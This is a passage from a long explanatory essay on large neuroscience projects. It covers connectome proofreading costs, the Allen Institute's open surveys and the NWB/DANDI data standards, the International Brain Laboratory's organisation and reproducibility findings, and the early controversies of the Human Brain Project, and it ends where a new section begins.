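Other projects have copied the arrangement. *Eyewire II*, a map of the mouse retina, has more than 30 member laboratories, its own rules on credit and a team that trains newcomers. Its consortium says no single laboratory could do the proofreading and annotation. The Fish1 connectome's *Open Access Policy* relies on the same editing system as FlyWire, and a public log attributes each change to a named user.

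### What researchers did with the maps

Early access to the fly map let several groups publish studies of finished portions while proofreading continued elsewhere. Karla Kaun's laboratory at Brown University, which made a small contribution to FlyWire, used the map to study how rewarding hungry flies find alcohol and discovered what she called "a hidden neuron". *Hunger Recruits a Parallel Circuit Encoding Alcohol Reward* describes using version 630 of the map to look up neurons' strongest partners, counting only connections of more than ten synapses. Scheffer and colleagues estimate that finding a neuron's partners used to take months in many cases and takes seconds with a public map.

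Researchers have kept using both maps since they were published. FlyWire's list of papers that used its map includes four preprints from the first eight days of January 2026, including studies of how flies walk forward and how they respond to carbon dioxide. For MICrONS, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an AI model trained on the mouse's responses to videos. The model's creators used it to relate the neurons' structure to what they respond to, which was possible only because MICrONS had recorded and mapped the same cells.

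The male fly map also drew attention on social media in September 2026, through many videos of virtual flies playing the video game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not simulate the full path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and could not play others. Such videos are good publicity, but the alcohol study is much stronger evidence that a map is scientifically useful.

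### How much proofreading would a mouse brain need?

NIH has begun a project to map an entire mouse brain, which will require about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of images. The fly figures give a rough idea of the proofreading involved. FlyWire's version 783 took 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, or about 33.1 person-years of 2,000 hours. Dividing by the number of neurons gives

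33.1 × 2,000 hours ÷ 139,255 neurons ≈ 0.475 hours, or about 28.5 minutes per neuron.

A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons. At the same effort for each,

70,000,000 × 0.475 hours ÷ 2,000 ≈ 16,600 person-years.

At $60,000 a year, that would cost about $1 billion.

This calculation assumes that the software performs as well on mouse tissue as on fly tissue, and that researchers would accept a map with a similar share of missing twigs. It also assumes that checking a mouse neuron takes no longer than checking a fly neuron, which is almost certainly too optimistic. Scheffer and colleagues note that an entire fly brain is about the size of the receiving branches of one large neuron in the mammalian cortex. If a mouse neuron took ten times as long to check, the total would rise to about 166,000 person-years.

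If a funder supported 100 proofreaders for ten years, or 1,000 person-years, automation would still have to cut the work per neuron about 17-fold, to 1.7 minutes, even on the optimistic assumption. A proofreader working at FlyWire's average speed could make only one or two edits in that time, compared with the average of about 22 per neuron in the fly. If mouse neurons took ten times as long, automation would have to cut the work about 166-fold.

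But proofreading time would not fall in proportion to the number of errors. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that each edit took much longer on average when a neuron needed fewer than five, presumably because the proofreader still had to inspect the whole neuron. With only 1.7 minutes per neuron, people could not look closely at all 70 million. The software would have to get most neurons right without help and flag the ones a person should check.

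### Attempts to make maps cheaper

E11 Bio is trying to give software more information to work with. In an electron microscope image, neighbouring neurons look much alike, so the software has to follow each one by its shape. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, adds genes that make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins. Each protein is either present or absent, giving

2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143

possible barcodes, excluding the one with no proteins at all. The barcodes don't have to be unique across the whole brain, as long as neurons that the software might confuse usually have different ones.

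E11 Bio (2025) describes how researchers read the barcodes. They embed the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it enough for a light microscope to show details that normally require an electron microscope. They then apply antibodies that stick to particular proteins, take images, wash the antibodies off and repeat with others. If the software loses track of a neuron's branch at a gap, it can search for the same barcode on the other side.

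The results so far come from a small piece of tissue. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* reports a test on about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, one hundredth of the volume that MICrONS mapped. Barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate for neurons that carried them, and the software reconnected branches across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* offers the DNA, code and data to other researchers, though the DNA is only for academic and nonprofit use.

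Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists E11 Bio as a focused research organisation founded in 2021. The organisation hopes to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least 100-fold. It expects part of the saving to come from cheaper imaging and segmentation, so proofreading might not have to improve that much. If an eightfold gain in accuracy cut proofreading time eightfold, the optimistic estimate for proofreading a mouse brain would fall to about 2,100 person-years, still about twice what 100 people could do in a decade.

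Bock, whose laboratory photographed FlyWire's fly brain, has chosen to work on smaller maps. He is now at the University of Vermont, where his $19 million project aims to image samples for researchers who lack access to the technology. They will be able to compare several small pieces of tissue without waiting for a map of a whole mouse brain.

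## What made open brain datasets usable by other laboratories?

Everyone who uses the fly connectome consults the same map. Recordings of neural activity are harder to share because they come from many separate experiments with different animals, tasks and equipment. In 2008 one laboratory launched CRCNS, a website where neuroscientists could post recordings for others to analyse. CRCNS had no format rules, so each contributor packaged the files differently. Years later, de Vries, Siegle and Koch reviewed the papers that CRCNS listed as using its data. They reported in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* that researchers had reused only 28 of its 150 datasets, and only four of those more than ten times.

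To use another laboratory's voltage recordings, researchers have to know where the electrodes were, what the animal saw or did at each moment, and which parts of the recording are unreliable. Contributors often leave some of this out. *A Comparison of Neuroelectrophysiology Databases* (2023) reports that many researchers keep their data or its description private, while others upload incomplete datasets. The table lists what a new user needs and how the Allen Institute supplies it for its mouse recordings.

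| Need | Example | How the Allen Institute supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A common format | Spike times in the same place in every file | Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) files |
| Metadata | The brain region, and the picture on the screen at each moment | NWB files and long technical documents |
| Quality measures | Whether a group of spikes really came from one neuron | The same quality criteria for every recording |
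| Code | Commands that find and load a session | AllenSDK, a free software package |
| Help | An explanation of how the institute processed a signal | Its own scientists, tutorials and a summer workshop |

### The Allen Institute's surveys

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, launched the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2003. In 2012 he committed another $300 million for the first four years of a ten-year plan, which brought his total to $500 million, according to the institute. That total is about ninety times the original budget for Neuropixels, but it supported a whole institute rather than a single product. The institute also receives money from governments and other foundations.

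Much of the Allen Institute's work consists of surveys, which are large, uniform datasets that staff collect without a particular hypothesis in mind. The early surveys mapped where genes are active in the mouse brain and how its regions connect. The Allen Brain Observatory then applied the same approach to neural activity. Each mouse sat on a spinning disk, free to run, and watched a standard set of patterns, photographs and film clips. In one survey, researchers genetically modified neurons to glow when active and recorded more than 63,000 of them through a microscope. In another, they used Neuropixels probes to record more than 40,000 units (probable single neurons) that passed the quality checks.

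The surveys required scientists from several disciplines, hardware and software engineers, research associates and project managers. De Vries and colleagues, who all worked at the institute, doubt that most academic laboratories could assemble such a team.

The Allen Institute released its first microscope data in July 2016 and its Neuropixels data in October 2019, both before publishing its own analyses. Less than a month after the Neuropixels release, an outside team posted a preprint that used the recordings to check its own results. FlyWire's contributors, by contrast, had wanted rules to stop rivals from publishing first. The Allen Institute could probably give up its head start more easily because producing public data was part of its purpose.

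Staff also had to decide how much processing to do before release. A table summarising each neuron's responses would have been easy to use but would have limited outsiders to questions the institute had already thought of. Raw data alone would have suited very few people, since a single Neuropixels session produces about 1.2 terabytes. The institute therefore published spike times alongside the mouse's running speed, its pupil size and the time each picture appeared, and put the raw data in cloud storage for anyone who wanted to process it themselves. It also built a website with summary plots for every neuron in the microscope survey. It later stopped making such sites because they were expensive and most users preferred to analyse the data with their own tools.

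When a question needs a new experiment, outside researchers can propose one through the OpenScope programme, and Allen Institute staff run it on the equipment they built for the surveys. This is especially useful to theorists who have no animals or microscopes. The data come out in the standard format, so other laboratories can use them too.

### What outsiders did with the recordings

By the end of 2022, de Vries and colleagues had counted 104 papers and preprints that reused the two surveys, with first authors at 50 institutions. Some of the work had little to do with vision, the subject of the surveys. Each probe had to pass through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to reach the visual parts of the thalamus, and it recorded activity there along the way. At least three groups used these hippocampal recordings. One of them found neurons that responded to particular moments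 in a film, and the responses disappeared when the frames were shown in random order.

Other groups used the data to test spike-sorting software. The institute had sorted its Neuropixels spikes with one program, Kilosort 2. An outside team compared Kilosort 2 with five other programs on the raw data from one session. More than 1,000 units appeared in the output of only one program, while just 73 appeared in the output of five or more. Comparison with simulated recordings suggested that most of the units found by only one program were false. The team could not have discovered this from the institute's published spike times alone.

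De Vries and colleagues also interviewed eight outside scientists about using the data. The scientists complained of slow downloads and unclear processing steps, and some had to learn to use a computing cluster. Most of these problems went away once they contacted the institute. However, all eight had published a paper, so we can learn little from the interviews about people who tried the data and gave up.

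Researchers can still misinterpret well-documented data. The microscope and the probes produce noticeably different measurements of the same brain areas, partly because each method is more likely to detect some neurons than others. A researcher who combined the two surveys without correcting for this could easily mistake a difference between instruments for a fact about the brain.

### A common format and a common archive

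A group of research organisations founded NWB in 2014 to help neuroscientists produce data that others could find, open, combine and reuse. The Kavli Foundation, a science philanthropy, provided most of the money for the prototype. NIH then awarded $2 million to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, and the Allen Institute to develop the second version, which reached the wider research community in early 2019.

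An NWB file from the Allen Institute holds everything about one recording session with one animal. The format keeps raw signals separate from results calculated from them and has set places for information about the animal, the equipment and the task.

In 1998, three rats flew on the Space Shuttle with electrodes in the hippocampus so that researchers could study place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. DANDI's *Place Cells in Space* describes the eight NWB files that now hold the data. They include each neuron's spike times, the rat's position in orbit, labels for the track it was on, and the firing maps from the original analysis. With these files, a newcomer can match each spike to the rat's position and redraw the maps. DANDI provides code for this, and the new maps closely match the ones made more than 25 years ago.

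Many laboratories deposit NWB files in the DANDI archive. DANDI requires this format for recordings of neural activity, so its software can read the metadata and build a search index automatically. Contributors can get a permanent identifier for a dataset so that others can cite it. According to DANDI (2021), users can analyse files on its cloud computers for free, without downloading them.

The archive had more than 450 NWB datasets by 2026, according to NWB's *NeuroDataReHack 2026*. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* reports that it held over 800 datasets in all, including brain imaging and other kinds of data, from about 12,000 subjects and 21 species. These datasets totaled about 885 terabytes.

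Even so, adoption has been partial. Most laboratories still record in their equipment's own format and convert the files later, which OpenGrants' *AqNWB* describes as inefficient and prone to error. The conversion often requires a dedicated programmer. Ghosh adds that researchers have little incentive to learn the format and often lack support from their institutions. In The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*, advocates of large AI models for neuroscience complain that too much data stays on the hard drives of the laboratories that collected it.

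Critics also say that NWB requires too little detail, especially about what the animal was doing. DANDI's brain viewer may illustrate the problem. It searches every mouse dataset in the archive for brain region names and electrode positions, but covers only 48 datasets. Some of the others may have labels that software cannot match to a standard atlas.

Finding and opening the right file is still difficult for many people. Magland, Ly and colleagues built an AI assistant that answers questions about datasets, and a program that writes an introductory notebook of working code for each dataset (*Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, 2025). They tried the program on 12 datasets, and specialists judged the notebooks generally accurate. A test with newcomers would have been more informative, since specialists already know how to open the files. AI models have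 improved a great deal since mid-2025, and this kind of help should be getting cheaper.

### How much reuse is there?

Most public datasets seem to attract few outside users. RADAR, a general repository for research data, is an extreme case. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) found that only 1.3 percent of its datasets had been referenced by researchers who had played no part in collecting the data. OpenNeuro, an archive of human brain imaging, does much better. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* identified 165 publications that reused at least one of 111 datasets, and the most popular dataset appeared in 28 of them.

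Reuse looks more common when researchers count papers instead of datasets. *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* (2026) used AI to classify roughly 4,400 articles and found that 43 percent reused existing data. The life sciences had the lowest rate, at 37 percent. These rates can be high even when few datasets are reused, because many papers can draw on the same popular collections.

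Citation counts miss much of a dataset's reuse. Google Scholar listed only five citations for a calibration dataset from Janelia, but de Vries and colleagues think more than 100 papers probably used it. Many of those papers instead cited the original research article or the website that hosted the data, and some cited no source for the data. De Vries and colleagues regret that the Allen Institute did not build permanent identifiers into its own surveys.

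Download figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Users had downloaded more than 8 petabytes from DANDI by 2025, about nine times the size of the archive, but that total may include repeated downloads by the same person and files that were never opened.

It is also possible to estimate what reuse saves. The OpenNeuro team calculated that collecting the reused data again would have required more than 21,000 visits by research subjects. At its estimate of $1,000 for each scanning session, that comes to

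21,000 × $1,000 = $21 million.

The search missed some papers, which lowers this figure. But many of the studies would never have happened if researchers had needed to pay for scans, so the real saving could still be smaller than the figure.

Scientists who share data may benefit as well. NeuroMorpho.Org collects digital tracings of the shapes of neurons. *Bibliometric analysis of neuroscience publications quantifies the impact of data sharing* compared 1,656 articles whose tracings were in the collection with 3,089 whose tracings were not. The first group averaged 8.91 citations a year, 44 percent more than the second group's 6.19. Sharing may not have caused the whole difference, since well-known laboratories might be both more likely to share and more likely to be cited. The same study found that scientists continued to reuse the data at a steady rate for at least 16 years after it was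 shared.

### Can a field standardise too early?

An early standard reflects the experiments its designers knew about. If it becomes popular, later researchers may have to force new kinds of data into an unsuitable format, and the standard becomes harder to replace as more programs depend on it. This is a serious concern in a field where methods change quickly.

NWB's developers have dealt with it by letting the format change. Laboratories can add extensions for data that the core format doesn't cover. The team has also added support for newer methods, such as software that tracks an animal's posture from video, and for a second underlying file type. Ghosh recommends keeping numbered versions of a standard and a record of how to translate between them, including the points on which experts still disagree.

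Changing a format can break existing software. When the Allen Institute updated its Neuropixels files to the latest version of NWB, older versions of its AllenSDK software could no longer read them. Extensions to the format can also make data hard for other laboratories to use again if every laboratory writes its own.

Keeping the raw data partly protects against a bad early choice. Because the original voltages were still available, the team that compared spike-sorting programs could revisit the institute's decision to use Kilosort 2. The experience of CRCNS and NWB generally favours agreeing on a basic format fairly early, as long as someone has the money to keep revising it.

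### Who pays for upkeep?

NWB's main grant came from the BRAIN Initiative, NIH's programme for neuroscience tools and data, and provided more than $1 million a year from 2021 until it ended on 28 February 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff*, the team had found no replacement before then. Oliver Rübel, one of the grant's two lead scientists, said "we're not filling potholes anymore," comparing NWB to a road that would stay open for a while without repairs.

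In January 2026 NWB was warning that the team maintaining the format would break up when its funding ran out. By May it had removed the warning but was still asking supporters to lobby funders, so it is unclear whether the team had found full replacement funding. Smaller grants still support particular pieces of software, and NWB scheduled an expanded training workshop for July 2026. The Kavli Foundation has also been paying researchers to re-analyse public data (*Kavli Announces 2025 NeuroData Discovery Grant Recipients*).

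The grant's total was probably a little over $5 million, or about 1 percent of what Paul Allen had committed to his institute. NWB lists 231 publications that reused data in its format, or roughly $22,000 of grant money per publication. This figure excludes the cost of the original experiments and of DANDI, and some of the papers would have appeared without NWB. Even so, it seems cheap compared with repeating the experiments.

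DANDI's prospects look somewhat better. It is one of eight archives that the BRAIN Initiative has funded since 2017, which together hold nearly 14 petabytes. *BRAIN Initiative*, from the National Institute of Mental Health (part of NIH), proposed continuing the programme. According to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative* listing, applications for the next round, which offers grants of up to five years, were due on 24 June 2026. But the archives have to compete for this money while the BRAIN Initiative's overall budget is under pressure.

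The new grants also exclude the creation of data standards, so DANDI could receive another five years of support while the format it requires has no maintenance team. Five years is also short for an archive, because researchers were still reusing NeuroMorpho.Org's data at a steady rate after 16 years.

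## What did a consortium of some twenty laboratories learn about working as one?

Two laboratories that store their recordings in the same file format may still be unable to combine them if they trained their mice differently or put their probes in different places. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL), the consortium behind the brain-wide mouse recordings, tried to remove these differences by having every experimental laboratory run the same experiment. Its main result appeared in 2025, eight years after the consortium launched.

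The IBL also treated its own organisation as an experiment and published what it learned in *Neuron*. The Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science* summarises the lessons. The foundation helped fund the project, and the people it quotes are current or former members, so an outsider's account might have been harsher.

### One experiment in a dozen laboratories

Neuroscientists proposed the consortium in 2016, according to IBL Core's *History*, and it launched the next year with money from the Simons Foundation and Wellcome. It began with 21 laboratories, about half experimental and half theoretical. By October 2025 it had 22 in six countries, according to the Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025). The Transmitter's *Gaëlle Chapuis*, a profile of the consortium's director of operations, reports that it had more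 than 75 members.

The founders modelled the IBL on ATLAS, an experiment with thousands of contributors at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Physicists there have to cooperate because they all need the same machine, but the IBL's members already had their own laboratories and could have gone back to working separately at any time.

Their first big argument was over what the mice should do. Theorists wanted a demanding task that would give them rich data, while experimentalists wanted one they could teach to mice in a dozen places, according to the Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research*. They settled on a harder version of an existing wheel-turning task. The pattern on the screen varied from obvious to invisible. It appeared on one side 80 percent of the time for stretches of 20 to 100 trials, and the mouse got no signal when the favoured side changed. When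 the pattern was invisible, the mouse had to guess from recent trials. Mice won the reward on 58.7 percent of these trials, against 50 percent for random guessing, so they had learned something about the odds.

The first laboratories to try the task got very different results. Small things can change how mice behave, and *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, the IBL's 2021 paper on the task, cites evidence that even the experimenter's sex can affect how they respond to pain or stress. A working group listed about 50 factors that might matter, including temperature, humidity, the animals' age and the protein in their food, and spent six months standardising them. A technician, Ines Laranjeira, noticed that laboratories were feeding their mice different diets and insisted on identical food. The problems then went away, although the group had changed several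 other things at the same time. The laboratories' results eventually became so similar that an algorithm could not tell which laboratory had produced them.

Interpretability researchers who study the same open-weight model can skip much of this work, because they all download identical copies. They still have to agree on the task, which the IBL's members found difficult.

### Recording from the same spot 121 times

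To find out whether mice that behave alike can still yield different recordings, the IBL's laboratories aimed a Neuropixels probe at the same agreed spot in every mouse, as well as at the other places they wanted to map. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) compared 121 of these same-spot recordings from ten laboratories. The planned path crossed five regions in the visual cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus.

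The laboratories marked each probe's track with dye and examined the brains under a microscope to see where the probe had gone. On average, probes had entered the brain 356 micrometres from the planned point, about five times a probe's width. Experimenters had moved some probes on purpose to avoid blood vessels, but those moves averaged only 104 micrometres. Several probes missed their targets in the thalamus entirely.

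No laboratory's aim was reliably worse than the others'. Banga and colleagues found almost no relationship between the aiming error and either brain volume or body weight. They suspect that the skull landmarks experimenters use to aim don't line up consistently with the brain underneath. Anne Churchland, a founding member of the IBL, attributes part of the error to differences in brain size in The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport*, but the data don't support this.

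The team then asked whether the signals differed between laboratories. They called a measurement reproducible if an analyst could not use it to tell which laboratory a recording came from. For their main test, they shuffled the laboratory labels many times and checked how often the shuffled data showed differences as large as the real ones. If this happened less than 1 percent of the time, they counted the measurement as not reproducible.

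| Measurement | Difference between laboratories |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons, firing rate, spike size, background signal and noise | None, except for spike size in the visual cortex |
| Share of neurons that respond to one event, such as the pattern appearing | One clear difference, in the visual cortex |
| Size of the response to one event | Some differences, mainly in the thalamus |
| A two-number summary of each neuron's average activity | 7 of 10 laboratories stood out when the team pooled all regions; 6 of 40 comparisons within a single region |
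| A 32-number profile of what each neuron responds to | None that a classifier could use to identify the laboratory |

Some of these failures matter more than others. The first row covers five measurements in five regions, or 25 tests. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22,

so the single failure there could easily be luck. Six failures in 40 comparisons are much harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The number fell when the team compared equal numbers of neurons, but some differences remained.

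Often one or two laboratories were responsible for the differences between laboratories. In one part of the thalamus, neurons recorded at one laboratory showed no average change in activity when the mouse moved, while those at another showed a large and consistent change. Banga and colleagues checked the mice's behaviour, their wheel movements and the positions of the neurons, and found no simple explanation.

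This should worry anyone who reads neuroscience papers, because measuring what share of a brain region's neurons respond to X is a standard way of deciding what the region does. These laboratories were also unusually well matched, and ordinary ones, with their own tasks and equipment, presumably differ more. Churchland advises relying on large populations of neurons and being wary of conclusions about single ones.

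### Throwing out a third of the data

The comparisons used only 82 of the 121 recordings. The team dropped 18 because equipment had failed or it could not reconstruct the probe's position, and five because the mouse had completed fewer than 400 trials. Another 16 failed a set of rules called RIGOR, which the consortium wrote for its own use and now offers to other laboratories.

Some of RIGOR's ten rules apply to a whole recording, which must have low electrical noise and yield at least one good neuron per ten channels in each region. People also inspect the data for sudden brain movement, seizure-like activity, dead channels and electrical artefacts. Ten of the 16 rejected recordings had too many bad channels.

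The remaining rules apply to single neurons. One of them checks for spikes that are too close together. A neuron can't fire again for a brief period after each spike, so if the spikes assigned to one neuron are closer than that, the sorting software has probably mixed in spikes from another. RIGOR accepts a neuron only if there is at least 90 percent confidence that less than 10 percent of its spikes are contamination of this kind.

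Many of the rejected recordings were obvious outliers, so removing them made the laboratories look more alike. But Banga and colleagues did not try other sets of rules, and their results don't show which of the ten rules help most or separate the effect of the rules from that of common equipment and training. A laboratory that adopted RIGOR on its own would get only part of the benefit.

### What the brain-wide map found

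The 2025 map is based on 699 probe insertions that reached 279 brain areas, and at least two laboratories covered each location. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), which hosted one of the laboratories and several of the engineers, reports recordings from more than half a million neurons. That figure includes signals that may mix several neurons, and the stricter count is 75,708.

The map lets researchers follow a decision through the brain. Signals about which side the pattern was on reached the visual part of the thalamus in about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex in about 42. They appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120 milliseconds and built up gradually there, as one would expect if those areas helped form the decision.

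In the tenth of a second before the mouse turned the wheel, about 4 percent of neurons carried information on the direction of the turn. Only 0.5 percent responded to which side the pattern was on when Meshulam and colleagues held the other variables constant. Some of the strongest choice signals came from the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, while the signals were weaker in many areas of the cortex, where researchers had often looked before. Almost every region responded to the reward, but much of that response may come from licking up the water, because the mice always licked when they were rewarded.

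Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out any account in which only a few brain systems produce the behaviour. Recordings alone can't establish that, but the map does show that recording from only a few regions misses most of the activity related to a decision.

A single institute could probably have made such a map. The Allen Institute had already run large surveys with its own staff, and with enough money it could perhaps have covered the whole brain. But one institute could not have found out how much results vary between independent laboratories, where most neuroscience is done.

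### Who decides?

The IBL makes decisions through a system called sociocracy. Any member can make a proposal, which passes unless someone objects. Members may object only if they think the proposal could harm the collaboration. Smaller working groups handle matters such as behaviour, publications or the concerns of trainees.

This helped people without much formal power, such as the technician who noticed the food, but it did not work automatically. Michael Häusser, one of the lead investigators, told the Simons Foundation that early on, senior scientists made decisions "without sufficient consultation". Olivier Winter, a programmer who had come from the oil industry, took no part in the leadership's discussions of software and data analysis. When cameras fell out of sync with the rest of the equipment, the laboratory heads did not treat it as urgent, and Winter pointed out that the fault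 was corrupting data. The consortium later gave staff and junior researchers their own voting representatives and began running anonymous surveys.

Churchland still thinks the system lets "a few loud, strongly opinionated voices" overshadow the rest. A rule that silence means consent probably makes this worse, because a postdoctoral researcher may hesitate to object in front of twenty professors, any of whom they might later ask for a reference.

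All this takes time. The International Brain Laboratory's *Policies* page lists 14 formal documents, including a governance charter and policies on conflict resolution, mentorship and membership. A very rough upper limit on the consortium's total labour is 600 person-years, which assumes 75 people working full time for eight years. The true figure must be well below that, because the consortium grew over time and many members had other projects. Even a third of that limit, 200 person-years, would be more than four times the labour spent proofreading the male fly connectome.

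### Credit and careers

Junior researchers took the largest personal risk, because they depend on first-author papers and the IBL's biggest papers name the consortium first, followed by a long list of people. The founders anticipated this, and in 2017 Abbott and colleagues promised that each postdoc could lead a separate project after helping with the shared map and that senior members would explain each person's contribution to hiring committees.

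The IBL kept the separate projects. Hannah Bayer, its former executive director, calls first-author papers "non-negotiable" for people looking for jobs. Postdocs therefore had to divide their time between the map and their own work, although they could use the consortium's data and tools for both.

For the shared papers, the IBL produced a contribution table that rates how much each author did on areas such as the concept, software, experiments and analysis. The journal *eLife* changed its policy, under some pressure from the consortium, so that it could print one. The tables only help if people read them, and Dan Birman, a former IBL postdoc, wants hiring committees to check them before assuming that someone in the middle of the author list did little.

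It is hard to tell how the bargain worked out. Bayer said in the consortium's fourth year that its first few alumni had gone on to faculty jobs, but they were too few to show how the rest would fare. Guido Meijer, one of the first postdocs to join, said around the same time that he didn't know how much employers would value the big papers. He had moved to another institute by the time the map came out. A project that takes eight years to publish its main result will outlast most postdoctoral contracts, so a funder who wants young scientists to join one has to pay for smaller results along the way.

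### Engineers, and errors that nobody expected

The IBL started with three research software engineers and now has about nine. In most neuroscience laboratories, scientists write analysis scripts for themselves. The IBL needed code that ran reliably in 10 or 11 places for people with very different levels of experience, and the engineers built and maintained it.

They also built dozens of automatic checks on incoming data. These missed a fault that made a few milliseconds disappear from the recordings every second, which someone eventually spotted by looking at the data. If three milliseconds vanished each second, an hour of recording would lose

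3,600 × 0.003 ≈ 11 seconds.

That is a very large error in a study where the visual thalamus and the visual cortex respond about eight milliseconds apart. An automatic check finds only the kinds of fault its designer anticipated. Birman recommends showing raw data to the experimenter during the recording or immediately afterwards, before the same mistake affects weeks of work.

Some widely used software also failed on some recordings when the engineers ran it on the whole collection. A single laboratory might never have noticed, since its own recordings resemble one another. In response, the engineers assembled test sets that covered the full variety of the data and split programs into parts they could check separately. They rewrote a version of the spike-sorting program Kilosort for this reason, according to the International Brain Laboratory's *Projects* page and Banga and colleagues. Interpretability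 tools could easily have the same weakness if their developers try them on only one or two families of models.

Many universities will only hire an engineer under a particular professor, so the IBL's lead engineers had to manage people over whom they had no formal authority. An engineer could get one set of priorities from the local professor and another from the consortium. A permanent team within one university avoids this divided management, but a consortium spread across several countries can't easily do so. In The Transmitter, the lead engineers also recount struggling to persuade personnel departments to pay an experienced engineer without a doctorate more than a new master's graduate.

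### From consortium to service

With the map finished, the IBL has entered a new phase that its members call "IBL 2.0", in which a central team of engineers, the IBL Core, works with outside laboratories on those laboratories' own experiments. The Simons Foundation pays for the engineers, and partners cover only the cost of collecting data, according to the International Brain Laboratory's *We’re seeking new project partners*.

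The first round produced seven partner projects. In one, a laboratory will film mice's faces while measuring their breathing, then train a model to infer the breathing from the video alone. If this works, the team could apply the model to the IBL's old videos and add breathing data to those recordings. Another project will study movement in macaques. A third, with University College London and the Allen Institute, will build general software for comparing ways of analysing video and microscope images. The core also advises, less intensively, a group of affiliated laboratories that it can't yet take on as full partners.

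The International Brain Laboratory attaches conditions to the free help it gives partners. They have to release their data publicly and share it with other members before publication, though members need permission to use it. The IBL also expects to be listed as an author on any work that comes out of the collaboration. This is a sensible way to credit engineers, but it could put off a laboratory that wants only a little technical help.

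The change makes sense because the engineers would still be needed after the scientists achieved their shared goal. Many of the scientists wanted to return to their own questions, but the software would decay without the engineers, and other laboratories needed their skills. More than 30 smaller projects had already reused the engineers' work by the time the lead engineers wrote about it in The Transmitter, so disbanding the team would have wasted much of what the funders had paid for.

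However, partners don't have to use the IBL's task or equipment, so their recordings won't combine into another map, and nobody will repeat the same experiment in ten places to see whether the results agree. The core also has to turn people away, whereas the old consortium had one main project to serve.

Members disagree about whether others should copy the original model. Birman expects every neuroscience project to be as large as the IBL within five years. Zachary Mainen, a founding member, says that "not every problem demands an effort on this scale" and expects individual laboratories to keep making discoveries. The IBL's second phase, with its collection of smaller projects, fits Mainen's view better.

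The service still depends heavily on one funder. IBL Core is looking for laboratories willing to apply for grants jointly so that it can support more projects than the Simons money allows. It planned to open its next call for partners in November 2026.

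## Where did large neuroscience projects disappoint, and what does the whole record show?

The International Brain Laboratory published its map, though it took eight years. Neuropixels and FlyWire also delivered roughly what they had promised. Such successes get most of the attention, so a funder who learned only from them would be too optimistic. The Human Brain Project (HBP), which the European Union supported from 2013 to 2023, never reached its best-known goal. It cost €607 million, at least 120 times the original budget for Neuropixels.

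### The promise to simulate a human brain

In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), launched the Blue Brain Project to simulate about 100,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. He later said that a larger project could simulate the human brain at the level of single cells within a decade. In 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal as one of two "flagships", each with a nominal budget of €1 billion over ten years.

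The Commission would provide only about €430 million of that billion, for a core project, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014). Scientists across Europe would have to raise most of the rest from other sources, such as national agencies, and the HBP's managers would then decide whose projects could join. The HBP therefore depended on the goodwill of laboratories it did not pay.

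The Human Brain Project lost much of that goodwill in 2014. Three people ran the project, two of them from EPFL. That spring they planned to drop its cognitive neuroscience programme, and the programme's 18 laboratories left. On 7 July more than 150 neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), asking for a transparent review of the project's science and management. Failing that, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on grants to individual researchers, and they pledged not to apply for partner projects. More than 800 scientists eventually signed. Zachary Mainen, who helped organise the letter, and Michael Häusser, who signed it, later became leading members of the International Brain Laboratory, so not all the critics objected to large projects as such.

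Frégnac and Laurent objected on scientific grounds that a simulation needs data to constrain it and a hypothesis to test. In 2014 there was no detailed wiring diagram to guide a simulation of the brain and no common format for recordings, and they could find no biological hypothesis in the HBP's plans. One of the project's directors had called it "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent replied that physicists at CERN share instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses. They also noted that the other flagship, on graphene, gave the leader of every subproject a seat on its executive board and had caused little controversy.

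HBP members said they were "saddened" by a letter that they felt divided the field, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The project's board then set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the HBP. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong--and How to Fix It* (Theil, 2015) reports that all but two of them agreed with the critics almost point by point. In March 2015 the committee advised the HBP to choose a few concrete objectives it could reach in time, restore cognitive neuroscience, open part of its budget to outsiders and describe its aims accurately. The board had already voted in February to disband the three-person executive, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015), and a board of 22 took over.

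According to Research Professional News, the mediators also warned that EU funding was shrinking and national agencies were reluctant to take part. The project did end with €393 million less than its nominal budget.

Theil puts more blame on the Commission than on Markram, because the Commission chose the project behind closed doors and then supervised it poorly. Markram's explanation is that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". That seems true, but the Commission could have found this out before committing the money.

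### What €607 million bought

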